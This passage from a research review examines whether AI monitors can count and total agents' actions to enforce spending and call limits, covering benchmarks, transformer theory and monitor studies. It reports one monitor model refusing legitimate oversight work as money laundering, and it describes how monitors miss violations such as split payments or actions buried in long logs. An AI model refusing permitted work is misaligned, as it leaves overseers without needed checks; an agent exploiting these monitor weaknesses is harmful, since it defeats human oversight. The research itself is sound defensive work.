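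The labels were designed to be easy, and it is often much harder to tell whether a reply to a customer was rude than whether a message is spam. But the small gain means that an overseer can fail to apply a spending cap correctly even when the log gives every amount and nobody would dispute which payments count.

In some failures, the model never gave a total. DeepSeek-R1 tried to label every item in its written reasoning, and 56% of a sample of 2,400 answers never reached a result. On texts of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of room on 64% of questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 45%. Setting GPT-5 nano's reasoning effort to high improved its results on short texts but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

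Other models left some questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of the total. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of the total. GPT-5.2 scores much worse on the benchmark, but it might be preferable as an overseer, because a company can send an unanswered case to a person, whereas a confident wrong tally gives no warning. If the company instead treats an unanswered case as one with no problem, every refusal is a possible miss.

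### Keeping a running total

An overseer that watches an agent live can update a total after each action instead of counting everything at the end. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. The model gets a dictionary that maps common words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds that to the running total.

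Without reasoning, almost all the models got the first step right, but errors soon accumulated. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual updates also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a correct addition to an incorrect total as correct, so errors carried forward in the total don't explain this decline.

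One cause was the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also became less accurate when it contained errors. With reasoning turned on, the effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier total was wrong. If the same holds for overseers, one that keeps a total without reasoning becomes less reliable after its first mistake.

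Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond about six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

Reasoning thus made a very large difference to how well models added distinct numbers, but none to their median capacity for counting identical letters. GPT-5 shows the contrast most clearly, since Dai and Fan found that it loses count at 101 letters. The gap was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4 (290 letters and 432 numbers) and almost absent for Gemini 2.5 Pro (119 and 120). The two tests have different pass marks, so only large gaps are informative.

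Two studies from 2026 tested models that write down a running total. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message, without reasoning. For each record, it wrote down how many it had seen so far, added two numbers and copied out some text. The counter was never wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 records. Dai and Fan found that the same model loses count at 25 identical letters when it has to count them all at once, which is much harder than adding one to the last number it wrote.

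When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model's running count went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered, so well over half of the lines had an incorrect count. The count also went wrong in every run when the inserted text was a list of the record codes seen so far, which was meant to help the model spot duplicates. The accuracy of the model's addition did not clearly change. An agent's log is full of material unrelated to the quantity being tracked, so the ledger without added text is the less realistic test.

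In a further experiment, Serval changed one of the model's own counts to a number ten too high. The model continued from that number in all 20 runs and never corrected itself. When each later message included a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps every time. In a follow-up test with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. Serval's software supplied the reminders, so the result supports letting software keep the count, though it comes from a single small model.

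The model also had to point out records that appeared twice, and it missed 20 of 80 repeats that came 150 records after the original. Late in the ledger it began to report new records as repeats, with 39 such errors among 3,740 new records, compared with one in the first half. An overseer that missed a repeat would count the same invoice twice, and one that mistook a new record for a repeat would leave out a real payment.

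The other study, *Parsing the Stream* (2026), compares keeping a running result with adding everything up at the end. Agents worked through chains of 120 linked steps, each with a value that belonged in the final result. When the software showed them every value but no running total, they succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs, and the failures were errors in the final addition. In two of the six failed runs, the agent had added only the first part of the list. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

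### Which of these tests resemble an audit log?

Entries in an audit log usually have a time, an identification number and often an amount. A model can refer to an entry by its number, write the new total beside it and move on to the next. Items in the running-total experiments can also be told apart, so those experiments are a better guide to how well a model tracks spending against a cap than the counts of identical letters. The median capacity of 50 applies mainly where log entries can't be told apart, such as a long run of retries with the same wording and no times.

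The running-total experiments are easier than working from a log in one respect, because every item on the list belongs in the sum. In a log, the overseer first has to find the relevant entries. The closest test to adding up quantities recorded in a log is the version of *Oolong* with the labels printed, where the items have dates and user numbers and the model has to pick out the right ones. Models scored only slightly higher on this version than on the one without labels. Length also matters. The median agent trajectory from SHADE-Arena is about 28,000 tokens, close to the 32,000-token texts on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 82 and GPT-5 scored 76, with partial credit included. A week of customer conversations would be far longer than the texts on which nearly every model scored below 50.

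If a log's entries aren't numbered, the company can number them so that the overseer can attach each note to a specific entry. The last entry's number is the correct count only if every entry should be included. If 140 of 900 entries are payments, the overseer still has to find those 140 and keep its own count.

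## Why do language models lose count?

Language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a long list of numbers (a vector) and update these vectors in a series of layers. Attention, which moves information between tokens, computes weighted averages, and these are badly suited to counting. This is one reason models that solve hard mathematical problems can lose count of a few dozen letters. Probes often find the correct count inside a model that gives the wrong answer, so it isn't the only reason. This research studied language models in general and didn't test overseers.

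### Attention computes an average

When a transformer updates a token's vector, it gives each token up to that point a score *s*, converts the scores into weights *w*, and uses the weights to average the tokens' vectors *v*:

*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ), output = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

The weights always add up to one. Suppose a log has *n* entries, *k* of them payments, and each entry is a single token. If one number in each vector is 1 for a payment and 0 for anything else, and all the weights are equal, the average of that number is *k*/*n*. For 60 payments in 1,000 entries it is 0.060, and for 61 it is 0.061. One more payment changes the average by only 1/*n*, so neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart as the log gets longer.

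The result is also a proportion, which is not enough to give a count. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a layer without information about the tokens' positions gives the same output for a sequence and for that sequence written twice, although the second contains twice as many of each token. Position information can fix this because it lets the model work out the sequence's length, *n*.

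Rounding can also erase small differences. Many language models use bf16, a number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, it can store only multiples of 1/256. The average is 0.800 if 400 of 500 entries are payments and 0.802 if 401 are. Both round to 205/256, so a later layer that received only this number could not distinguish 400 payments from 401.

Rounding alone does not explain the limits researchers have measured. A model has thousands of numbers per token and many attention computations per layer, so it doesn't have to rely on a single average. Changing the separator between the letters greatly reduced how far Claude Sonnet 4.6 could count, even though its number format presumably stayed the same.

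### Proofs that counting is hard, and what they assume

Yehudai and colleagues relate the difficulty of counting to two sizes, *d*, which is how many numbers each token's vector contains, and *m*, which is how many different tokens are in the vocabulary. If *d* is at least *m*, each kind of token can have its own place in the vector. Attention can then build a table of how often each kind occurs, and a transformer with a single layer can count exactly. If *m* is larger than *d*, different kinds of token have to share places, and their counts interfere. Once *m* is at least twice *d*, there are inputs on which the table's error grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's length. Real models are in this position, since their vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens and their vectors contain several thousand numbers.

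A transformer can avoid the interference by giving weight only to the tokens it has to count. If there are *c* of them, each gets a weight of 1/*c*, and the layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately after attention, has to turn 1/*c* back into *c*. As *c* grows, successive values of 1/*c* get very close together (1/50 and 1/51 differ by 0.0004), and Yehudai and colleagues prove that the network has to grow in proportion to the longest text it must handle.

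Their most general result covers transformers with any number of layers. For some sequence of *N* + 1 tokens, the error in the count is at least

*N*/2 − (*HK*₁*K*₂)^*L* · *R* / (*m*^(1/*d*) − 1)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of attention heads (separate attention computations) in each layer and *R* the maximum size of the token vectors. *K*₁ and *K*₂ limit how much attention and the feed-forward networks can magnify a small difference. The result depends heavily on these limits. With vectors of 4,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 150,000, *m*^(1/*d*) − 1 is about 0.003. Even if (*HK*₁*K*₂)^*L* · *R* were only 1, the formula would rule out exact counting only beyond roughly 670 items. In a network with dozens of layers and heads, that product could easily be far larger, and the formula would then not rule out exact counting at any practical length.

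The hard case in the proof also differs from an overseer's usual problem. The sequence consists of many copies of one token followed by a token with a very similar vector, and the model has to count how often the last token occurs. It may confuse the two tokens and answer *N* instead of zero, whereas an overseer near a limit has to tell 50 from 51.

Another proof, in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024), compares a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. As the sequence grows, the vectors from which the model produces its answer become arbitrarily similar for the two versions. When the difference is smaller than the number format can store, the model has to give both the same answer. The proof assumes that the token vectors are bounded and that information about position fades to nothing with distance.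 If it doesn't fade, the two versions may stay distinguishable.

In tests of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the difference between the versions shrank nearly to the limit of the number format's precision at about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed this, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the versions distinguishable. Dai and Fan also measured a median counting capacity of 50, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the letters in their test were already separated by commas and some models counted past 600.

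*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how attention squeezes counts together. It studies a single attention layer that has to count one kind of token in a sequence with an end marker. If the sequence contains only *n* of those tokens and the marker, the tokens' combined attention weight is *n*/(*n* + *b*), where *b* is the marker's weight relative to one token. With *b* = 100, the first token raises the combined weight by 0.0099 and the 101st by only 0.0025. Because these steps are unequal, multiplying the combined weight by a constant can't give the exact count for every *n*.

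Such a formula can still give the right count after rounding, but the model's parameters have to grow with the maximum length. Without normalization (a step that rescales each vector to a standard length), they must grow in proportion to the maximum length. With a learned form of normalization after attention, they must grow only with that length to the power of 3/4. If the model picks from a list of possible answers, which is closer to how a language model writes a number, its parameters can stay small, but the margin between the right answer and its neighbours shrinks in the constructions the researchers give.

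Shaffy and colleagues prove which parameters would let a model count, but training may not find them. Small transformers that Yehudai and colleagues trained to count in sequences of 50 tokens, for example, failed on longer sequences. Among existing models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 made much smaller errors than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The researchers attribute this to training on code, mathematics and synthetic logic problems. According to Dai and Fan, no theory predicts or rules out counting at any particular length in real models.

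### Where the count goes missing inside the model

Researchers use linear probes to test whether a model has lost the count or still represents it but fails to output it. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict the true count from the model's internal vector at one layer. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the count is present at that layer, although the model may not be using it.

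Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often the word "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Two answered correctly. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B always answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B always answered 14. Probes still predicted the count almost perfectly at the layers where these wrong answers formed. The models that failed also spread their attention over the words about as evenly as those that succeeded, so it had not collapsed onto a few words.

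Venkatesh then found the top-ranked number at each layer by converting the layer's vector into an answer as if that layer were the last. In Llama 3.2 1B, the top-ranked number was 12 before the feed-forward network in layer 14 and 8 after it, whether the list had 8 words or 15. In all three failing models, the wrong answer was settled 85–93% of the way through the network. Switching off the responsible part in Llama 3.2 1B changed some answers but never produced the right one, so that part contributes to the error but isn't the only cause. Putting commas between the words fixed the error in the other two models. The study used single prompts and mostly lists of about ten words, so it is weak evidence about larger models and longer logs.

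Other models miscount in other ways. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The models had to say how many items each list contained without reasoning first. Qwen2.5 32B was right every time on lists of ten common words but only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. OLMo 2 32B tended to answer with one of a few mid-sized numbers, and 99% of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers for lists of common words were too low.

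These patterns are evidence against two common explanations, that models miscount because the tokenizer splits words into pieces and that they miscount because attention becomes too thin as the list grows. All seven models did better on random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though those lists had about four times as many tokens per item. The strings are also easier to tell apart, so this doesn't rule out every problem with tokens. If thin attention were the cause, accuracy would fall steadily with length, and odd numbers would not be harder than even ones.

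A learned preference for certain numbers seems to be part of the cause. Qwen2.5 32B already did 47 percentage points better on even lengths than on odd ones before it was trained to follow instructions, and the gap grew to 77 points afterwards. Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B also made this kind of error outside quizzes, when they had to state how many arguments they would pass to a tool.

When the seven models answered wrongly, a probe still found the true count 85–96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled answers. This suggests that a small repair near the end of the network could help, but the one Ait Hou and colleagues tried fixed only some errors and introduced new ones. Reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward network corrected 20–25% of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, so two models can make the same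 mistake for different internal reasons. In a broader test on Qwen2.5 32B, the change fixed 84 answers and broke 182.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, blames miscounting on a mismatch between how a model stores the count and how its output layer represents digits. Retraining only the output weights for digits let the model pick the right digit in 61–100% of cases, depending on the task, when it had to answer with a digit, but its accuracy in free text was zero. Retraining a small part of the attention mechanism brought free-text accuracy to 83%. The output mismatch may be real, but the greater success of the second repair suggests that something also goes wrong before the output layer.

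All three studies used short lists or simple tasks and found the correct count inside models that answered wrongly, but they disagree about why it doesn't reach the answer. Dai and Fan probed six open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, within and beyond their counting limits. Up to the limit, a probe in an early layer gave the exact count 69–96% of the time, and a probe in the last layer did clearly worse. Beyond the limit, no probe recovered the exact count. The early probe's estimate still rose with the true count, but more slowly, while the last-layer probe's estimate fell as the true count rose.

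So models may lose count in two ways. On short lists, the model's internal count is correct, but later layers fail to carry it through to the output. On long sequences, the internal count becomes too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring numbers, as expected from the proofs about attention. This would reconcile most of the findings, though no study has tracked a single model from one kind of failure to the other.

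Probe results need some caution because a probe that appears to detect the count may be detecting the prompt's length, which grows with the list. Dai and Fan tested sequences that mixed the counted symbol with others and found that they could read count and length separately. A probe may also work only over the range it was fitted to. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted one to lists of 3 to 10 items and applied it to lists of 11 to 15, its predictions levelled off at about 10.

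Changing a model's internal vectors is a better test of what it uses. When Dai and Fan altered the number that the probe reads at the end of the prompt, the models' answers almost never changed. Shifting the count at every item in the sequence changed the answers of three of the six models. They also replaced the vectors of the last 8 to 12 items with vectors from a sequence of a different length. The count then continued exactly from the other sequence's number in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, but in fewer than half of the cases for Gemma 4 26B and the larger gpt-oss-120b. These models seem to carry something like a running count from item to item, which a single average at the end of the prompt would not explain.

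### What written reasoning changes

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) gives a general reason why writing out the count should help a model. Counting one item at a time takes a long chain of updates, each based on the last. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of updates in a row before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start the next update from there.

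Listing the items before giving the number can make models much more accurate on short lists. When Ait Hou and colleagues told three models to do this, all three became 97–100% accurate on lists of 10 to 15 items. One of them, OLMo 2 32B, had got almost none right without listing the items.

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning on a task closer to an audit. They scattered up to 20 records, each stating a city's score in an audit, through passages of essays 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long, and asked how many records each passage contained. They compared 12 open-weight models, or pairs of related models, with and without reasoning, using 30 passages for each combination of passage length and number of records.

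Without reasoning, accuracy fell quickly as the number of records rose. In passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning improved every model's average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

| Model | Exact answers without reasoning | Exact answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 96.5% |
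| Ministral 3 8B | 50.1% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 28.4% | 59.8% |

Reasoning helped less when passages were longer. When the researchers included passages of up to 100,000 tokens, Qwen3 32B averaged 73% with reasoning, down from 98% on the shorter ones. On the longest passages with a single record, the model did worse with reasoning (14 of 30 correct) than without (22 of 30), mostly because it used up its 4,096 output tokens before answering.

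Shan and colleagues also examined how two of the models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, find the records. Without reasoning, attention spreads over many records just before the model answers. With reasoning, the model lists the records one after another, and some attention heads concentrate on the next record each time. The internal signal of how many records the model has passed is also much clearer. A simple classifier given a single vector from Qwen3 8B could identify the record's place in the order 98% of the time with reasoning and 46% without. That comparison used only correct, numbered lists, so the written numbers may explain some of the difference.

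The final answer then depends on the written list and hardly at all on the original records. When researchers erased the information in the records after Qwen3 8B had written its reasoning, the model's accuracy stayed at 97%. When they erased the information in the list instead, accuracy fell to 1%. If an overseer that works this way leaves a payment out of its list, it will probably leave that payment out of its total too, even though the payment is still in the log.

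The model's internal representation of its position in the list also matters. When the researchers replaced an earlier item's vectors with a later item's, Qwen3 8B skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and usually carried on from the wrong place.

These gains are consistent with Dai and Fan's finding that reasoning leaves the median capacity for counting identical letters unchanged, because each record names a different city and the model can tell which ones it has listed. Although that median didn't change, reasoning raised the capacity of two of the six open-weight models by 64% and 113%. It lowered that of a third by 40%, because that model recounted the letters in groups until it ran out of tokens.

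### How small errors add up

Listing the records turns one hard judgement into many easy ones, but each of them can fail. Shan and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. If the model needs *N* steps and each fails with probability γ, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

P(exact count) = (1 − γ)^*N*

If a model has an independent 1% chance of failing on each item, it counts 100 items exactly only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For *N* items with a failure rate of γ per item, the chance of an error is roughly *N*γ when *N*γ is much smaller than one. With five items and a 1% failure rate, the model makes an error about 5% of the time.

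| Failure rate per step | 10 items | 20 items | 100 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |

To count 100 items exactly 95% of the time, a model could afford only about one failure in 2,000 steps.

The formula describes the tests with reasoning fairly well. The researchers added a constant chance of failure that does not depend on the count, and let γ differ between passage lengths. When they left out one count at a time and predicted it from the others, the predictions for the median model were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. But the tests stopped at 20 records, so the figures for 100 and 400 items are extrapolations. Predictions for longer passages were poor. On passages of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens, formulas fitted to passages of up to 20,000 tokens were off by 18 points for Gemma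 4 31B and 44 points for Qwen3 32B, even when they allowed γ to rise with length.

The researchers also inferred γ from the final answers, without observing the individual steps. Real failures may not be independent, since models that keep a running total without reasoning make more errors once their history contains errors. Failures can also offset each other, as when a model misses one record and counts another twice, leaving the final count correct.

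An inexact count can still lead to the right verdict. Suppose an agent has made 100 calls, and the overseer has a 1% chance of omitting each one from its count but makes no other mistakes. If the limit is 99 calls, a single omission hides the breach, so the overseer misses it 63% of the time. If the limit is 95, the overseer has to omit at least five calls to miss the breach, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

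## How do AI monitors perform on rules about amounts and counts?

Nagarajan and colleagues ran the closest test of AI monitors on quantity rules. Their monitors scored well on a spending rule, but could have scored just as well without adding anything up. Tests of bookkeeping and financial auditing involve longer calculations, but they have no agent to oversee.

### Checking rules against a ledger

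The study uses 900 trajectories, 300 each from SHADE-Arena, τ-bench and τ²-bench. In half of the SHADE-Arena trajectories, the agent completed its hidden side task. Agents serve airline and retail customers in τ-bench and handle telecom support in τ²-bench. One model, the writer, turned each trajectory into a ledger, a short factual record of what the agent did, without seeing any rules. Another model, the reader, then received one rule and either the ledger or the full trajectory, and returned a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

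The writer and the reader were both the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model. For comparison, the 31-billion version also read the full trajectories. Nagarajan and colleagues tried two kinds of ledger. The narrative ledger describes every action in prose, with its amounts and outcomes, and averaged about 1,900 tokens on SHADE-Arena and 1,000 on τ-bench. The structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including a list of actions and a count of operations.

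A ledger is meant to reduce how much a monitor has to read. Checking one SHADE-Arena trajectory against eight rules, one at a time, took about 240,000 tokens when the 12B model reread the trajectory for each rule. With a narrative ledger it took about 49,000, including the tokens used to write the ledger. The study groups its rules into eight sets, and most of the rules don't involve quantities. The 12B model did better with the narrative ledger than with the full trajectory on four sets, and there was no clear difference on the other four.

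### What the scores measure

The study reports accuracy as AUC, the "area under the curve". This is the chance that the monitor gives a higher suspicion score *s* to a randomly chosen trajectory that broke the rule than to a randomly chosen one that complied, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(*s*_breach > *s*_compliant) + ½ P(*s*_breach = *s*_compliant)

A monitor that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every breach above every compliant trajectory scores 1.

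Three of the rules limit a total or a count across several actions. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's trajectory numbers, gives the score of a hypothetical monitor that ignores amounts and counts. This monitor checks only whether the agent used a payment tool, changed any order, or completed any charge or refund.

| Rule | Breaches | 12B, full trajectory | 31B, full trajectory | 12B, narrative ledger | Imaginary monitor |
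|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments above $100 in total (SHADE-Arena) | 28 of 271 | .924 | .986 | .965 | .994 |
| Changes to two or more orders (τ-bench) | 31 of 152 | .943 | 1.000 | .984 | .649 |
| Charges or refunds above $100 in total (τ-bench) | 79 of 300 | .703 | .810 | .666 | .950 |

On the SHADE-Arena spending rule, the imaginary monitor does better than all the real ones. Only 31 of the trajectories involved a payment tool, and in 28 of those the agent went over $100. The real monitors ranked the other three below all 28 breaches, but three compliant cases are far too few to show that a monitor can tell $90 from $110. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly conclude that results on this rule are little evidence that monitors can combine facts.

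Even with more compliant cases, a high AUC would not show that a monitor adds exactly, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor that mistakenly halved every total would count $40 as $20 and $300 as $150, and still rank the $300 case higher. It would also count $180 as $90 and might miss the violation, but this would lower the AUC only if some compliant trajectory got a higher score. A monitor can also catch a single $400 flight without any addition, and the study doesn't report how many agents passed $100 only through several smaller payments.

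The readers also never had to state a total. They wrote about 25 tokens per check, enough for a verdict and a score but not for a running total. In one variant, the 12B model first listed the relevant actions with their amounts. Its score on the SHADE-Arena spending rule fell from .924 to .894, so listing didn't help there. But that rule hardly requires addition, so it is a poor test of whether listing helps models add.

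A monitor can rank trajectories well and still give useless verdicts. When the 12B model read full trajectories and had to answer yes or no, it answered "violates" in 94% of checks, although for most rules, agents had committed violations in well under a third of the trajectories. A company using such a monitor would have to set a cut-off on the suspicion scale, using trajectories with known answers.

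### Counting to two

Of the three rules, only the one about orders clearly required the monitors to count. Of the 121 trajectories that complied, 85 changed exactly one order, so noticing that the agent had changed something was not enough to identify a breach. The 31B model ranked every breach above every compliant trajectory, and the 12B model came close.

However, telling one order from two is a very easy counting task, so a perfect score here doesn't show that the same monitor could tell twenty violations from twenty-one.

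The τ-bench rule on charges and refunds was much harder. All the monitors did worse than the imaginary one, which suggests that addition was not their main problem. The agent completed a charge or refund in 101 of the 300 trajectories, and the 31B model scored .940 on those. Its overall score of .810 therefore implies that it scored only about .80 at separating breaches from the 199 trajectories with no completed charge or refund. It was worse at detecting that no money had moved than at telling large totals from small ones.

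There are two likely reasons. First, for half of the trajectories, the readers saw the results of the agent's tool calls but not the calls themselves. Second, it is hard to say what counts as a charge or refund. The researchers had to correct their own answer script for this rule, and it now adds up payments, certificates, the prices of returned items and price differences on exchanges.

The 31B model did better than the 12B model. On the 101 trajectories, the 31B model scored .940, while the 12B model scored .754 with the full trajectory and .751 with the narrative ledger. Averaged over both τ-bench rules, the 31B model scored .905 and the 12B model with the narrative ledger scored .825, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

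### What a ledger loses

A stricter test used five pairs of cases, with the purchase limit one cent above the largest stated total in one version and one cent below it in the other. The 31B model and the narrative-ledger reader judged both versions correctly in all five pairs, and the 12B model with the full trajectory did so in four. The 12B reader with structured ledgers did so in three pairs, but in only one when the ledger writer had extra training. Five pairs are too few to rank the better monitors. The trajectory already stated the total, so the test required finding and comparing amounts but not adding them.

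Structured ledgers probably did badly here because they often leave out amounts. In one case, the agent made ten purchases and the ledger reduced them to a single line without the amount. That line was enough to enforce a limit of eight purchases, but not a limit of $500.

Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 successful actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The structured ledger kept that detail next to the action in 30% of cases, and the narrative ledger in 71%. Most of the losses came from repeated actions that the writer had merged into a count, such as "ten tickets booked". Spending caps are meant to catch this kind of repetition, but the structured ledger still scored .969 on the SHADE-Arena spending rule, slightly above the narrative ledger. This is another sign that the rule didn't depend on adding up amounts.

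Ledgers can also throw off a count in several other ways:

- *Cut-off records.* With a limit of 1,600 tokens, 61 of 100 narrative ledgers stopped in the middle of an action. Anything the agent did after that point was missing from the record, so a count based on it would be too low.
- *Invented repetition.* Writers with extra training sometimes got stuck in a loop and listed more actions than the agent had taken. This happened on at most 2.3% of SHADE-Arena trajectories but 6–9% of trajectories in which agents operated a computer. The study discarded these ledgers and, in most of its results, scored the agent as compliant.
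- *Actions by the wrong party.* In τ²-bench the customer can also change settings, and the ledgers often failed to record who had acted. In 14 trajectories the customer had switched on roaming and the narrative ledger didn't attribute it. The reader wrongly blamed the agent in 12 of them, compared with none of the other 247 compliant trajectories.

Narrative ledgers are worse still for quantities that require judgment. On two rules that depend on what a message contained or whether the user had asked for something, the 12B reader scored .559 with narrative ledgers, barely better than guessing, and .685 with full trajectories. A monitor can't count rude replies from a ledger that doesn't preserve what the agent wrote. The researchers advise organisations to keep the original trajectories, because any later check that relies on the ledger will miss whatever it left out.

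### Longer trajectories

A monitor that checks spending or call limits may have to read a long record, and monitors can get worse as the record grows. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, on bank-transfer trajectories ranging from under 10,000 to more than 50,000 tokens. They lengthened many of them by inserting harmless email and file searches. Each harmful trajectory had a harmless counterpart, and the monitor rated both for suspicion on a scale from 1 to 5.

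One of the four kinds of violation involved a total. The agent was not allowed to send $9,500 in one transfer, so it made three transfers of $3,100, totaling $9,300, with harmless messages in between. The monitor has to connect the three transfers to catch this.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap in suspicion between harmful and harmless trajectories shrank to almost nothing beyond 50,000 tokens. The gap shrank most steeply for split payments and payments to an address that differed from the right one by a single letter. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused to judge the split payments. It declined every case shorter than 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it took the task as a request to help with money laundering.

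The monitors did better with a ledger. For most kinds of violation, the gap stayed above 1.5 points even on the longest trajectories. But Yang, Muhamed and colleagues wrote a separate ledger prompt for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had to look for anything suspicious, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model what to look for. Ledgers also helped less with split payments in some cases, because the second model didn't always flag a neutral list of transfers as suspicious.

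Nagarajan and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length. On rules about single actions, the 31B model scored .937 on the shortest third of a sample of 100 SHADE-Arena trajectories and .903 on the longest third. Their monitors had a specific rule to check, and one action was enough to decide each case. A spending cap is also a specific rule, but the evidence is spread across several actions, as it is with split payments.

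Neither study provides much evidence about very long records. Nagarajan and colleagues left out the 11% of SHADE-Arena trajectories that were longer than about 65,000 tokens, and the longest group in the other study starts at 50,000 tokens. Models kept losing accuracy well beyond that length on the *Oolong* counting questions.

Neither study isolates counting, nor do the general monitor benchmarks described earlier. To isolate it, researchers would have to ask the monitor for its tally, or vary the number of events while keeping the rest of the log the same.

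### Models that audit accounts

Auditing a company's accounts involves much the same four steps as checking a quantity rule. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on company filings to the US financial regulator. In the numerical part, the model got a section of a filing, about 36,000 tokens long on average, and had to extract a reported figure and work out what it should have been. The best model answered 13.86% of the 332 numerical questions correctly.

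For most models, 70–83% of the failures were calculation errors, and about 10–27% were errors in finding the reported figure. The test conditions weaken this as evidence that models can't do the arithmetic. The models had no tools and at most 512 tokens for the whole answer, so a model that reasons in writing would often run out of tokens before finishing. The models are also old by now, and GPT-4o is the only proprietary one.

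All the questions in this part were about figures known to be wrong, so the test can't measure false alarms. *AUDITFLOW* (2026), a later system for the same kind of check, has the same limitation.

False alarms were the main problem in a test that also included correct financial statements. For *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took statements from 43 large US companies and changed one number in some copies by between 0.5% and 20%. The main comparison used 43 correct statements and 62 with an error that could be detected from the information the model was given. Of the 14 models with complete results, nine flagged 95–100% of the correct statements as inconsistent. A test with only faulty statements would have made these nine look excellent, because a model that flags every statement catches every error.

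Panda attributes the false alarms partly to missing information and partly to the prompt, which listed relationships to check. The statements show only some of a company's figures, so the visible items may not add up to the stated total even when nothing is wrong. An overseer has the same problem when its log omits some payments. If the visible payments total $400 and the agent reports $460, the agent may have misreported or the log may be incomplete, and the overseer has to decide which.

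One model caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. The test included only 43 correct statements, though, so the model's true false alarm rate could be a few percent. When the statements used rounded figures, as real ones do, it caught only 79% of the errors. Rounding makes correct figures disagree slightly, so a model that tolerates small differences will presumably also miss small errors.

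### Models that keep accounts

In bookkeeping, a model's mistakes can carry over into later totals and make them less accurate. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes AccountingBench, in which the research group Penrose had models close a real software company's books each month for a year. The strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but later balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

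Some of the errors came from putting transactions in the wrong category, and the models struggled to correct earlier entries. An overseer that keeps its own running total of an agent's spending could accumulate errors in the same way. The test covered only one company and models from 2025.

Newer models with tools still make many mistakes. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks in ten invented companies. The models could run code and use spreadsheets and accounting software. Accountants wrote a checklist for each task, with about 14 items on average, and another model graded the work. Mercor built the test with Ramp, which has its own AI accounting product.

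Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the checklist items. It reached 59.4% on reconciliation, in which the model compares two sources and explains the differences. This is the work closest to an overseer's. No model fully completed more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, or more than 2.6% in all eight. A company that relies on an overseer needs it to be right every time, so the 2.6% figure matters more than the average score.

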